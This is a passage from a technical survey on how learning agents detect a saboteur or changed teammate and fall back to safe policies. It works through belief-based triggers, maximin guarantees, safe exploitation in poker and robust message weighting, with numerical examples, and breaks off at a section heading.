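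The method has a theorem that limits false alarms. If an unchanged player departs from its strategy with probability at most ε per step, setting n to the order of log δ / log ε makes a detected change genuine with probability 1 − δ, because n independent mistakes in a row have a probability of at most εⁿ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, n = 3. The theorem does not limit the detection delay. A saboteur that fails 90% of the time produces three failures in a row after about four rounds on average, but a teammate that fails half the time takes 14. DriftER also needs the other player to stay the same while the agent learns a model of that player, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out.

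### Running error on observed actions

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, designed OPS-DeMo for tasks in which rewards are too rare to reveal a change. The agent watches only the other player's actions and keeps a running error for each type in its library. If a type gave probability p to the action that the player took, the error for that step is 1 − p. The agent adds this error and subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness:

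new running error = old running error + (1 − p) − [α × e₁ + (1 − α) × e₂]

Here e₁ is the average error if the player is of that type, and e₂ is the average error if it picks actions uniformly at random. The strictness α is between 0 and 1. The agent keeps the running error between zero and a threshold. When the error for the type it currently assumes reaches the threshold, it switches to the policy for the type with the lowest running error. It then halves that type's error so that it does not switch again too soon.

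Because the running error for the reliable type cannot fall below zero, a teammate's long record of helping does not delay detection of a change. The error is at or near zero after ten helpful rounds or ten thousand, and the same number of failures brings it to the threshold.

The strictness setting, α, determines how many helpful rounds it takes to offset a failure. For the reliable type in the Joint-or-Solo game, e₁ is 0.095 and e₂ is 0.5. With α = 0.9, a failure adds 0.81 to the running error and a helpful round removes 0.09, so ten helpful rounds offset one failure. With α = 0.99, it takes 18. A reliable teammate fails about once in 20 rounds, so under the stricter setting its failures would easily accumulate and eventually cause a false alarm.

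Mridul and colleagues tested α from 0.8 to 0.99 with two predators hunting two prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The teammate switched from one prey to the other every 100 steps. Stricter settings detected the switches sooner and kept the agent's belief about the teammate correct more of the time, though Mridul and colleagues warn that they can also produce false positives. With OPS-DeMo, the agent's average reward per episode was 90.0, compared with 60.1 for a single policy trained with a switching teammate, and its results varied much less. The comparison favoured OPS-DeMo because its library contained both of the teammate's policies and the single policy had no memory of the teammate's earlier actions.

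A change in a teammate's behaviour is not always a reason to switch to the fallback. With α = 0.9, the running error for the reliable type tends to rise whenever a teammate fails in more than about 9.5% of rounds, but Joint earns more than Solo until the failure rate reaches 60%. If a teammate's rate of help dropped from 95% to 80%, OPS-DeMo would detect the change, but the agent should keep playing Joint. The saboteur type would also fit this teammate badly, and its running error would climb to the threshold. OPS-DeMo must still choose one of the two types, and Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen policies to future work. A trigger based on a payoff floor would avoid this problem because it depends only on whether the agent is earning enough.

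### How much fast detection is worth

In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the agent detected a change in its partner and what happened afterwards. They simulated two robot arms sharing a 60 by 40 centimetre workspace. The partner followed one of four scripted behaviours and switched to another once per episode. For example, it might stop moving objects towards the agent and start getting between the agent and its target.

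UA-ToM predicts the partner's next movement and combines the prediction error with a learned summary of recent history. It detected 85.7% of changes within three steps (150 milliseconds), compared with 33.2% for a standard recurrent network and 30.4% for a Bayesian method. All the methods detected every change within five steps, so a five-step cutoff would not have distinguished them.

In 200-step episodes, agents with a detector averaged 1.11 collisions after the change, compared with 2.34 for agents without one. But the faster detectors were hardly safer than the slower ones, with 1.01 collisions for UA-ToM and 1.15 for the recurrent network. In a further test with 300-step episodes, the advantage of having a detector disappeared.

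| After the change, 300-step episodes | Changes detected | Collisions | Steps spent within 15 cm of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| UA-ToM | 97.5% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| LIAM, an earlier method that models the partner | 97.3% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Agent told the exact moment of change | 100% | 2.6 | 5.3 |

LIAM detected almost as many changes as UA-ToM but spent nearly three times as long dangerously close to the partner. An agent with perfect knowledge of the change was no safer than one that ignored it. Naik and colleagues attribute the fully informed agent's close approaches to its abrupt change of course, although its result differs from UA-ToM's by less than the variation between runs. A good trigger therefore helps little unless the agent switches to a policy that is safer in its current situation.

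They also tested UA-ToM in Overcooked, with a saboteur among the possible teammates. All teammates cooperated identically for the first 30 to 50 steps. In the hardest setting, UA-ToM's average detection rate minus one standard deviation was 87%, compared with 57% for the recurrent network. The detectors had learned from labelled examples of scripted behaviour, so we can't tell from these results how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of saboteur.

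### When no known type fits

An agent whose library lacks the right type can keep failing while it expects success. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in this state permanently. To detect the problem, the agent has to test each type separately against the evidence.

Using Bayes' rule, the agent mistakes the teammate that helps in 45% of rounds for the saboteur. Over 20 rounds of Joint, this teammate helps nine times. The probability that a saboteur would help at least nine times is about 0.00006, and the probability that a reliable teammate would help at most nine times is below one in a billion, so the agent should reject both types.

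*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) develops a general version of this test for behaviour that depends on the history of play. The agent uses the type it is testing to generate imaginary records of the teammate's actions. It scores how well the real and imaginary records fit the type's predictions. It then calculates a p-value, which measures how unusual the real score would be if the type were correct, and rejects the type if the p-value is below 0.01. The agent can test each type separately or the mixture of types given by its current belief.

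Fifty imaginary records were enough for accurate results, even when the other player had 20 possible actions. In games with randomly generated behaviour, the test's accuracy was often close to 100%. However, a score that only compared how often each action occurred was very poor at rejecting wrong types, because the random behaviours all produced similar action frequencies in the long run. Combining it with another score largely solved the problem.

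The test was less accurate with players that adapted to the agent. It usually accepted correct types but often failed to reject wrong ones. A wrong type may differ from the player's true type only in how it responds to actions the agent never takes. Accuracy improved when the agent acted at random and so provoked more of these responses.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent that persistently rejects its hypothesis could form a new one or fall back on a maximin strategy. They measured accuracy as the share of time steps with a correct verdict, so an occasional false rejection had little effect on their results. It would matter more for an agent that switched permanently at the first rejection, because the agent would run the test at every step and its chance of a false alarm at some point would be well above 1%.

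Rejecting every type also does not mean that the teammate is harmful. Falling back with the 45% teammate would give up half a point a round, which is a modest loss if the agent has no better estimate of how often the teammate helps.

### Combining messages and behaviour

A saboteur may send plausible messages while doing its job badly, or send suspicious messages while doing its job well. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from messages and job performance in a simulated fleet of robot taxis in San Francisco. A central planner sends taxis to passengers according to the positions the taxis report. A hostile taxi pretends to be near a waiting passenger, gets the assignment, and never turns up. A single hostile taxi could destabilise a fleet with 35 honest taxis, which were just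 enough to meet demand.

The planner checks messages by comparing each reported position with an independent source. The comparison gives a trust score between 0 and 1, which the planner averages over 67 minutes. To judge behaviour, it keeps a count for each taxi, with credit for completed pickups and penalties for passengers who give up waiting or whom the taxi should already have collected. It then classifies the taxi by a simple rule:

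- **Adversarial:** either the messages or the behaviour give strong evidence against the taxi.
- **Cooperative:** both give strong evidence in its favour.
- **Suspect:** anything else.

The planner removes adversarial taxis permanently but continues to use suspects while it gathers more evidence. This keeps the fleet from losing honest taxis on weak evidence, but it also leaves hostile ones in service for longer.

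The position check caught large lies early but had trouble with small ones. The behaviour check was slower but did not depend on the size of the lie, and it removed no honest taxis in the comparison of the monitors. The monitor that combined both checks had the lowest overall cost and left the fewest hostile taxis in service.

The behaviour check is slow because its settings are cautious. A taxi starts with one unit of credit and one of blame, each penalty adds a quarter of a unit of blame, and the planner removes the taxi only when credit falls to a tenth of the total or less. A taxi that never picks anyone up is therefore removed only after 32 penalties, though one abandoned passenger can lead to two penalties. Each completed pickup offsets nine penalties, so past good behaviour delays detection here too. Francos and colleagues did not test hostile taxis that complete some of their trips.

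The delay caused lasting harm when the planner used rollout, a method that simulates the future to compare possible assignments. Until the planner removed the hostile taxis, its simulations treated them as working taxis, and passengers piled up. When it simulated only ten minutes ahead, cancellations could keep growing even after the removals. Simulating further ahead helped it recover. With 49 honest taxis, one hostile taxi and a 30-minute horizon, rollout did better than a simpler assignment rule with the same monitor, because the spare taxis made it easier to clear the backlog.

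### Losing the evidence after a switch

An agent that has switched to Solo gets no new evidence about its teammate's behaviour. BPR+ then has no informative rewards, DriftER has no prediction to check and OPS-DeMo has no action to score, so a false alarm becomes permanent unless the agent has a rule for switching back. The same happens to an honest taxi that the planner has removed by mistake, because it gets no more passengers and so cannot show that it is honest.

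A milder form of the problem can affect an agent that has not switched. If its policy leads to the same events with two different types of teammate, the agent cannot notice when a teammate changes from one type to the other. Researchers call this shadowing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one strategy copies the agent's last move, and another cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The agent cannot tell these two strategies apart while both players keep cooperating.

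The remedy in BPR+ and DriftER is drift exploration, in which the agent occasionally departs from its best policy to check whether anything has changed. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *An exploration strategy facing non-stationary agents*, built drift exploration into the algorithm R-MAX#. They proved that R-MAX# detects an opponent's switch and learns a new model from a finite number of samples.

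For an agent playing Solo, drift exploration means trying Joint again from time to time. The agent can decide when by assuming that an unreliable teammate has a 1% chance per round of becoming reliable, perhaps through a repair. Suppose two failures have lowered the agent's belief b from the 99:1 cap to 0.23. During Solo play, b slowly rises, and after 17 rounds it passes 0.353, so the agent tries Joint.

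If the teammate was reliable all along, it will probably help, and the agent will go back to Joint. The agent then loses about 94 points to the false alarm, instead of 5.5 points a round for the rest of the task. If the teammate is a saboteur, it will probably fail again. The belief then drops to 0.03, and the agent waits another 41 rounds before the next trial. The agent loses 3 points on average in a trial round with a saboteur, so these trials lose it less than 0.1 points a round.

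Such trials carry little risk only because a failed round of Joint does no lasting damage. If a failure could cause a collision or delete work, the agent needs evidence that it can gather without relying on the teammate. For example, a taxi planner could keep checking the positions that a removed taxi reports. This would show whether the taxi had started reporting its location accurately, but not whether it would pick up a passenger.

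## Maximin fallbacks: guaranteeing a minimum payoff

Triggers based on beliefs or predictions can fail when the agent's models of its teammate are wrong. An agent can instead track its own average payoff and switch to its maximin policy when that average falls below its security value, the most it can guarantee whatever the teammate does. This rule needs no model of sabotage, and in simple repeated games its guarantee has been proven for any teammate. But the proof covers only the long-run average, and a teammate can do a lot of damage before that average falls far enough to trigger the switch.

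### Calculating the security value

For a single round, the agent can find its maximin policy with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent takes action x, and let u(x, a) be the payoff when the teammate takes action a. The program looks for the probabilities that make v as large as possible while satisfying

Σₓ q(x) u(x, a) ≥ v for every action a.

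The security value is the largest payoff v that the agent can guarantee. The agent only has to consider the teammate's individual actions, because a random mix of actions cannot give the agent a lower expected payoff than the worst action in the mix.

Solo is deterministic, but in other games the maximin policy can be random. If the agent and the teammate each go left or right and earn 10 only when they match, always going left has a worst case of 0, while choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 5. The guarantee fails if the teammate can see the result of the toss before it moves.

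### Powers and Shoham's three criteria

*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) treats the security value as one of three things to demand of an agent that plays a known game over and over with an unknown player. The designer first picks a target class of players that the agent should handle especially well. After enough rounds, the agent's average payoff should then meet three conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

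- Targeted optimality: with a player from the target class, the average is within ε of what a best response would earn.
- Compatibility: with a copy of itself, the average is within ε of the payoff from a good Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses to each other, and a good one is an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- Safety: with any player whatsoever, the average is at least the security value minus ε.

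The number of rounds may grow only polynomially as the designer makes ε and δ smaller or the game larger.

Suppose the teammate in the Joint-or-Solo game can choose whether to help. Playing Solo with a teammate that never helps is then a Nash equilibrium, because neither member gains by changing its behaviour alone. But it gives a payoff of 4, while playing Joint with a teammate that always helps gives 10. The compatibility criterion therefore rules out a pair of cautious agents that meet the safety condition by ignoring each other forever.

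Powers and Shoham decided against a stricter and more popular requirement, no-regret, under which the agent must do at least as well as the best single action would have done against the other player's actual moves. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a player that copies its last move can meet that requirement only by always defecting. This earns it 1 a round, whereas cooperating would have earned it 3.

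### The algorithm and its tests

Their algorithm, later called MetaStrategy, targets stationary players, which choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It has three phases:

1. Explore. The agent opens with a strategy called Bully, which commits to the mix of actions that pays best if the other player adapts to it. If Bully earns too little, the agent may switch to a best response to what it has seen so far.
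2. Classify. The agent compares the other player's early action frequencies with its recent ones. If they are close, it assumes the player is stationary and chooses a best response to the whole record. If they differ but Bully has been paying well, it stays with Bully. Otherwise it will keep responding to the most recent rounds.
3. Play above a floor. Before each block of rounds, the agent checks its average payoff. If the average is below the security value minus a margin, it plays the maximin policy for that block. If not, it plays the strategy it chose in the second phase.

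A mistake in the second phase can lower the agent's earnings but cannot break the safety guarantee, because the floor check uses only payoffs. The agent returns to its chosen strategy if the average recovers.

Powers and Shoham state a theorem that the algorithm meets all three criteria after a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³ × 1/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs. For the Joint-or-Solo game with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that expression is 160,000 before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Such a guarantee is better suited to software that interacts millions of times than to a rescue robot.

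In tests on GAMUT, a suite that generates many kinds of games from the game-theory literature, MetaStrategy played against six learning algorithms, four fixed strategies and itself for 200,000 rounds per game. The score was the average payoff over the last 20,000 rounds. MetaStrategy scored higher than the others with every type of player except itself. Bully scored higher against MetaStrategy, because MetaStrategy gives way to a player that does not adapt. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, MetaStrategy came a close second.

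These scores leave out the first 180,000 rounds, so they do not show how much the agent lost while exploring. The tests are good evidence that an agent can guarantee itself a minimum payoff and still earn a lot among self-interested players. They are weak evidence about saboteurs, because none of the other players set out to ruin a shared result.

### How much betrayal the floor allows

Suppose the agent in the Joint-or-Solo game plays Joint while its average payoff is at least 4, and switches to Solo when the average drops below 4. The teammate helps for ten rounds, which earns 100 points, and then never helps again. After n failures the average is 100/(10 + n). This is exactly 4 after 15 failures, so the agent switches only after the 16th, when the average is 3.85. From then on it earns 4 a round, and the average climbs back towards 4, reaching 3.96 by round 100.

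| Helpful rounds before the betrayal | Failures before the switch | Points lost in the failed rounds, compared with Solo | Final total, compared with Solo throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 10 | 16 | 64 | −4 |
| 100 | 151 | 604 | −4 |

The agent never ends up more than 4 points behind an agent that played Solo from the start, however long the game lasts. But each helpful round adds 6 points to its lead over Solo, and a treacherous teammate can erase that lead. A belief-based trigger with the odds capped at 99:1 would have switched after two failures. With the saboteur that still helps in 10% of rounds, the agent would lose its 60-point lead in about 21 rounds on average.

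In return, false alarms are extremely rare once the agent has a lead. A reliable teammate that has helped ten times in a row will almost never bring the average below 4. If the agent instead applies the floor from the first round, without a lead, it has about an 87% chance of eventually abandoning the teammate that helps in 45% of rounds, although Joint earns 4.5 with that teammate. After ten helpful rounds, the chance is about 7%. This is a good reason to start checking the floor only after an exploration period, as MetaStrategy does.

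The margin also determines whether the agent ever tries Joint again. With no margin, the switch is permanent, because Solo yields exactly 4 and so can never bring the average back up to 4. With a margin of 0.5, the agent switches after the 19th failure, and three rounds of Solo bring the average back to 3.5. It then tries Joint again. This gives a wrongly suspected teammate another chance, but if the teammate never helps, the agent eventually wastes one round in eight on Joint. It then loses an average of half a point per round for as long as the game lasts, or about 500 points in 1,000 rounds.

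A designer who worries about betrayal can average over recent rounds only. Suppose the agent switches permanently once the teammate has helped fewer than twice in the last five rounds. If the teammate stops helping after ten helpful rounds, the agent switches at the fourth failure and loses 16 points instead of 64. Its total still cannot fall far behind Solo's, because every stretch of five rounds before the switch averaged at least 4 points per round. In any given five rounds, a reliable teammate has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing this test, but the 45% teammate has a 26% chance.

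### Players with memory, and larger teams

Many players react to what the agent does, so they are not stationary. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extends the target class to players whose choices depend only on the last k rounds. Its algorithm, Manipulator, keeps the maximin fallback but replaces Bully with a strategy that offers the other player a fair deal and punishes it for refusing.

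The extension exposed a problem with exploration. One player might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the second player. Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding such players from the target class or requiring only that the agent get the best payoff still available after it has explored. The exploration time grows exponentially with k. In the GAMUT tests, Manipulator did best in nearly every kind of game but was weaker in the most adversarial ones, such as rock-paper-scissors, where there is no deal to offer.

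*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) covers games with more than two players. Each agent sorts the others into stationary players, players that follow the same cooperation protocol, and the rest, who it assumes may be colluding. The cooperating agents agree on a joint plan that maximises their total worst-case payoff while giving each of them at least its own security value. If their payoffs fall short of the plan, they work out who has stopped cooperating, exclude that player and plan again. An agent left with no partners plays its maximin policy but still assumes that stationary players will carry on as before, which can guarantee it a higher payoff than treating every player as hostile.

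When one member of a team can no longer be trusted, the remaining members can therefore often guarantee a higher payoff together than separately. Consistent with this, the algorithm did particularly well in experiments where two copies of it faced one outsider. A single copy facing two outsiders did less well and often had to fall back on its individual maximin policy.

The same experiments show how much an agent gives up by playing maximin all the time. In two-player games between copies of the same algorithm, agents that always played maximin averaged 0.103, compared with 0.496 for the new algorithm. With four players, the averages were 0.023 and 0.559.

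*Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) presents CMLeS, an algorithm that reduces the exploration required. CMLeS needs only an upper limit on the other players' memory and finds the actual length itself. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where the limit was set to ten rounds, it identified within about 2,000 rounds that the other players were reacting to the last five. It was playing almost optimally by round 20,000. Copies of CMLeS playing each other also converge to a Nash equilibrium without agreeing on one beforehand.

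CMLeS compares its average payoff with the security value less often than MetaStrategy does, only before each new learning run. If the average is too low, it plays its maximin policy until the average is within ε of that value. In a game like Joint-or-Solo, this reduces the average loss per round but does not recover the lost points. An agent that has fallen 40 points behind Solo needs a total of 400 rounds to bring its average within 0.1 of 4. All the other players in the experiments had bounded memory, so only the proof supports the safety guarantee.

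### Limiting the risk without giving up on the teammate

An agent can also choose a policy between full trust and maximin, accepting a limited loss in the worst case for a higher payoff if its model of the other player is right. Most of this research comes from poker, where the other player is an opponent whose weaknesses the agent wants to exploit.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured how much a best response can lose to opponents it was not built to beat. Their best response to a weak poker program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from A60, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of seven other programs. For comparison, a player that folds every hand loses 750. A program that played close to a Nash equilibrium did not lose to any of the seven programs it was tested against, but it won only 93 from A60.

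Their solution, the restricted Nash response, is the agent's best strategy if the other player behaves as the agent's model predicts with probability p and otherwise does whatever is worst for the agent. With p = 0 this is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For any p above zero, no strategy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model. In poker, the agent could greatly reduce its possible losses while giving up only a little of its winnings against the modelled player.

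The Joint-or-Solo game has no such favorable trade-off. An agent that plays Joint in a quarter of rounds averages 5.375 points with a reliable teammate and 3 with one that never helps. Each point it risks adds 1.375 points to its average payoff with a reliable teammate, whether it risks one point or four. The restricted response is therefore always Solo for p below 0.42 and always Joint above. Partial trust is more useful in tasks with many separate decisions, where the agent can rely on the teammate when a betrayal would do little harm.

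Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a check on the finished strategy. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. It models only statistically clear deviations from equilibrium, then computes restricted responses for several values of p. For each response, it searches the entire game for the opponent strategy that would hurt it most, and it plays the response only if the resulting loss is within a fixed budget. A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings, but the expected loss stays within the budget even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy in advance.

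Li and Huang gave the agent a budget of 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, and had it play 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. By the end of play it won 0.209 chips a hand, compared with 0.034 for an agent that either played the equilibrium or switched fully to a best response. An agent that mixed the equilibrium with a best response half the time won 0.227, but its worst case was a loss of 2.04, almost 14 times the budget. The opponent most like a saboteur showed an obvious weakness at first, then counterattacked once the agent tried to exploit it. Against this opponent, the agent with the budget lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

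The certified agent was slow to exploit opponents whose weaknesses were small and scattered. It had begun to exploit only one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, and seven after 5,000 hands. Its certificate also requires a game small enough to search completely. For a larger task, a designer could train a saboteur against the policy and measure the damage, but a worse teammate might exist that the training did not find.

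### Risking only what the agent has banked

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) let how much the agent risks depend on the history of play. Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the method in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and an empty bank. When the opponent makes a mistake that benefits the agent, the agent adds the benefit to the bank. It counts only what the opponent must have given away, so a win through lucky cards adds nothing. Once the bank covers the worst-case loss from playing a best response to its model of the opponent, the agent can play that response. In expectation, its total never drops below what the equilibrium strategy guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent while keeping this guarantee, but they later disproved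 the conjecture.

In the Joint-or-Solo game, this agent would never play Joint. Solo yields 4 whatever the teammate does, so the bank stays empty, and a round of Joint risks 4 points. The designer would have to lend the agent 4 points for a first try. Each helpful round would then add 6 to the bank and each failure would remove 4. After ten helpful rounds the bank would hold 64 points, exactly enough for 16 failures. The floor on average payoff with no margin is thus the same rule as a bank with an opening loan that covers one failed round.

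Jeary and Turrini adapted the method to games too large for an exact equilibrium. Their agent measures its bank against the worst case of whatever default strategy it has. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also start from the observation that the default may be exploitable. The default's worst case is a more realistic standard for a robot, because its designers may know the worst case of its fallback policy but not whether a better fallback exists.

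### Which guarantees need a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the maximin policy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so an agent that plays it gives up no payoff against a perfect opponent. In a cooperative task, the agent can give up a lot of payoff, such as when it plays Solo with a reliable teammate.

In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposed a compromise between Nash equilibrium and maximin policies for games that are not zero-sum. In his model, each of the other players has probability ε of doing the most harm it can and otherwise plays a best response. In his example, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge, and each can swerve or go straight. In one Nash equilibrium, both swerve with probability 0.9, while the maximin policy is always to swerve. The first driver should follow the equilibrium if ε is below 0.1 and the maximin policy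 if ε is above 0.1.

In the Joint-or-Solo game, suppose again that the teammate can choose whether to help. If it otherwise wants the team to succeed, Joint earns 10(1 − ε), so the agent can play Joint until the chance of sabotage, ε, reaches 60%. But Solo with a teammate that never helps is also a safe equilibrium for every ε, because a teammate has no reason to help an agent that is working alone. The definition therefore does not determine which of the two the agent should play. A safe equilibrium also does not guarantee a minimum payoff, since Joint still earns 0 with a teammate that never helps. Damer and Gini proposed another method for two-player games that need not be zero-sum, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, in which the designer sets both a safety margin and a level of confidence in the prediction.

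| Method | Games covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MetaStrategy, Manipulator, CMLeS | Repeated games with known payoffs, zero-sum or not | Long-run average close to the security value |
| Restricted Nash response | Two-player zero-sum | Best result against the model for a given worst case |
| Banked winnings | Two-player zero-sum | Expected total no lower than the equilibrium guarantees |
| Li and Huang's certificate | Two-player zero-sum, small enough to search | Expected loss per hand within the budget |
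| Safe equilibrium | Any payoffs and number of players | No floor |

A designer can still use the zero-sum methods against a suspected saboteur by treating the teammate's payoff as the negative of the team's. The guaranteed minimums then hold whatever the teammate wants, because the proofs cover everything it could do. This assumption is essential for the restricted Nash response. If the unpredictable part of the teammate's behaviour were modelled as maximising the shared payoff, the agent's policy would rely on help where it needs protection from harm.

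### When the security value is worthless

If a robot cannot move a heavy box alone, its security value is zero boxes. Every policy then has the same worst case, so every policy is a maximin policy and meets the safety criterion. The average number of boxes moved cannot fall below zero, so the trigger never fires, and the agent would keep pushing forever beside a teammate that never pushes.

The designer can give the trigger something to measure by including losses from failure in the payoff. If each wasted attempt uses 1 point of battery charge and parking uses none, parking becomes the maximin policy and the agent has a reason to stop. Parking protects the battery but does not move the box.

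A teammate that can spoil half of the agent's solo work lowers the floor from 4 to 2. After ten helpful rounds, the agent would then wait for 41 failures before switching, instead of 16. The agent would therefore wait longer with a teammate that could do more harm, even if the teammate never interfered, because the security value reflects what the teammate could do. If the teammate can spoil everything, the floor is zero and the agent never switches. The designer does better to reduce the teammate's power to interfere, for instance by withdrawing its write access, before calculating the security value of what remains.

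Maximin can also be the wrong response to a fault. If a broken teammate helps at random in half of all rounds, Joint earns 5 on average, but a maximin agent plays Solo and earns 4. It plans for the worst possible teammate even when it has good evidence that its teammate is only unreliable.

### When early damage lasts

The repeated-game guarantees depend on every round starting afresh, so that the agent can explore, lose some points and average the loss over later rounds. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have to take actions with irrecoverable consequences before it can learn the best response. Their criterion therefore applies only after an initial period of experimentation. They leave games where the situation changes between rounds for future work. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* covers such games when the number of stages is limited, and presents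 a method whose expected payoff is above the minimax payoff with high probability.

The distinction matters in a slightly modified version of the running example. Suppose the task lasts 100 rounds and the first failed round of Joint damages the agent's equipment, so that Solo yields 2 points per round from then on. Playing Solo throughout guarantees 400 points. An agent that checks its average against 4 would again play Joint through ten helpful rounds and 16 failures, then play Solo for the remaining 74 rounds at 2 points each and finish with 248.

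To keep the guarantee of 400 points, the agent has to check before each round of Joint what its final total would be if the teammate failed in that round and never helped again. After ten helpful rounds it has 100 points, and a failure in the next round would leave 89 rounds of Solo worth 178, for a total of 278. Risking another round is safe only after 26 helpful ones, when the worst possible total is 406. The agent cannot reach that point safely, because a failure in any earlier round would leave it short of 400. The maximin policy is therefore never to play Joint, even with a teammate that helps 95% of the time.

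## Self-sufficient modes: acting without a teammate's messages or sensor data

In the Joint-or-Solo game, the fallback is a single action that always gives a payoff of 4. A real agent needs a whole fallback policy, which a designer has to build. The most direct choice is a self-sufficient mode, which uses only the agent's own observations and actions. This protects the agent from a teammate's false messages and bad sensor data, but it does not stop the teammate from interfering, and it cannot replace help that the task requires.

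Unlike Solo, a self-sufficient mode can still let the agent collect evidence about the teammate. The agent can keep receiving the teammate's messages, compare them with what it observes, and start using them again if they prove accurate.

### Weighing each message

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, trained teams of five simulated agents with a method called ADMAC. The agent first scores each possible action from its own observations. It then scores the actions again in light of each message, and adds these scores in proportion to how reliable the message seems:

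total score(a) = own score(a) + Σⱼ wⱼ × message score(a, mⱼ)

P(a) = exp(total score(a)) / Σ over all actions b of exp(total score(b))

Here mⱼ is the message from teammate j, and the weight wⱼ is its estimated reliability, between 0 and 1. The agent cooperates fully when every weight is 1 and uses only its own score, which depends only on its own observations, when every weight is 0.

Suppose an agent can search left or right. Its own scores are 1 for left and 0 for right, because it has already searched the right side and found nothing. A teammate then reports that the target is on the right, which gives message scores of 0 for left and 3 for right. With a weight of 1 on the message scores, the agent goes right with a probability of 88%. The probability falls to 40% with a weight of 0.2 and to 27% with a weight of 0.

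The agent therefore has no switching threshold. Yu and colleagues avoided one because useful messages contain things the agent does not know, so it can rarely be sure that a message is false. However, a low weight does not set a fixed limit on the harm. If the message score for right were 30 instead of 3, a weight of 0.1 would have the same effect as full trust in the original message. Several false messages with low weights can also add up. A designer who wants a guarantee has to set a distrusted teammate's weight to exactly zero.

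The weights come from a separate program, the reliability estimator. Yu and colleagues first trained the team without any attacks, then collected about 300,000 examples from a mixture of genuine messages, random ones, and ones optimised to mislead. They defined the best action as the one the agent would most probably take if nobody had tampered with the messages, and labelled a message reliable if its score for that action was above its average score for all actions. A genuine message can therefore be labelled unreliable if it steers the agent away from the best action, and a false one reliable if it does no harm.

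They tested the team on three tasks with four kinds of attack that the estimator had not seen in training, and measured how many steps the agents took to finish. Overall, ADMAC did better than an undefended method, a method trained under attack, and a majority-vote method. The team did even better with a hypothetical estimator that made no mistakes, so errors in judging messages accounted for much of the remaining damage.

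Yu and colleagues did not test the agent with every message weight at zero. Its own scores might be unreliable without messages, because the agent learned them while receiving messages at full weight. Leaving out all messages in some training episodes would give the agent practice at working alone. Even then, it would struggle in Treasure Hunt, one of the three tasks, because each agent knows the location of only one treasure, which it cannot collect itself. Without messages, it has no information about the treasures it can collect.

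### Relying on a majority of honest senders

The majority-vote method in that comparison is Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), from Sun, Zheng and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022). During training, the agent sees only k randomly chosen messages at each step. When deployed, it works out what it would do with every possible set of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed. It does not judge individual messages.

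In one test, nine agents searched for food, so each agent received eight messages. With k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs of messages. If an attacker controls two of the eight messages, 13 pairs contain at least one false message and 15 contain none. If an action gets 14 or more votes, at least one must therefore come from a pair with no false messages. For numerical actions, honest pairs are in the majority, so the median always lies within the range that honest messages would produce. With k = 3, only 20 of the 56 possible sets would contain no false messages, so the guarantee for numerical actions would fail.

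The agent can count the votes at every step and could switch to a self-sufficient mode if no action gets 14 votes. AME has no such mode and always acts on messages.

Sun and colleagues compared these agents with one that never communicates. Under strong attacks, an undefended agent sometimes did worse than the agent without communication. AME did about as well with one or two false messages as it did without an attack. With three false messages, its guarantee no longer applied, but it still did better than the undefended agent.

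AME works only if fewer than half of the messages are false, so an agent needs at least three teammates to withstand one liar, and an agent with only one partner gets no protection. Honest teammates must also know roughly the same things. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed badly even without an attack, because a majority vote discards information that only one teammate has. Their comparison under attack also put AME at a disadvantage. Each agent received four messages, so AME could tolerate only one false message per step. If an attacker corrupts each message with a probability of 0.3, at least two of the four are false in 35% of steps.

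### Checking a partner's sensor data

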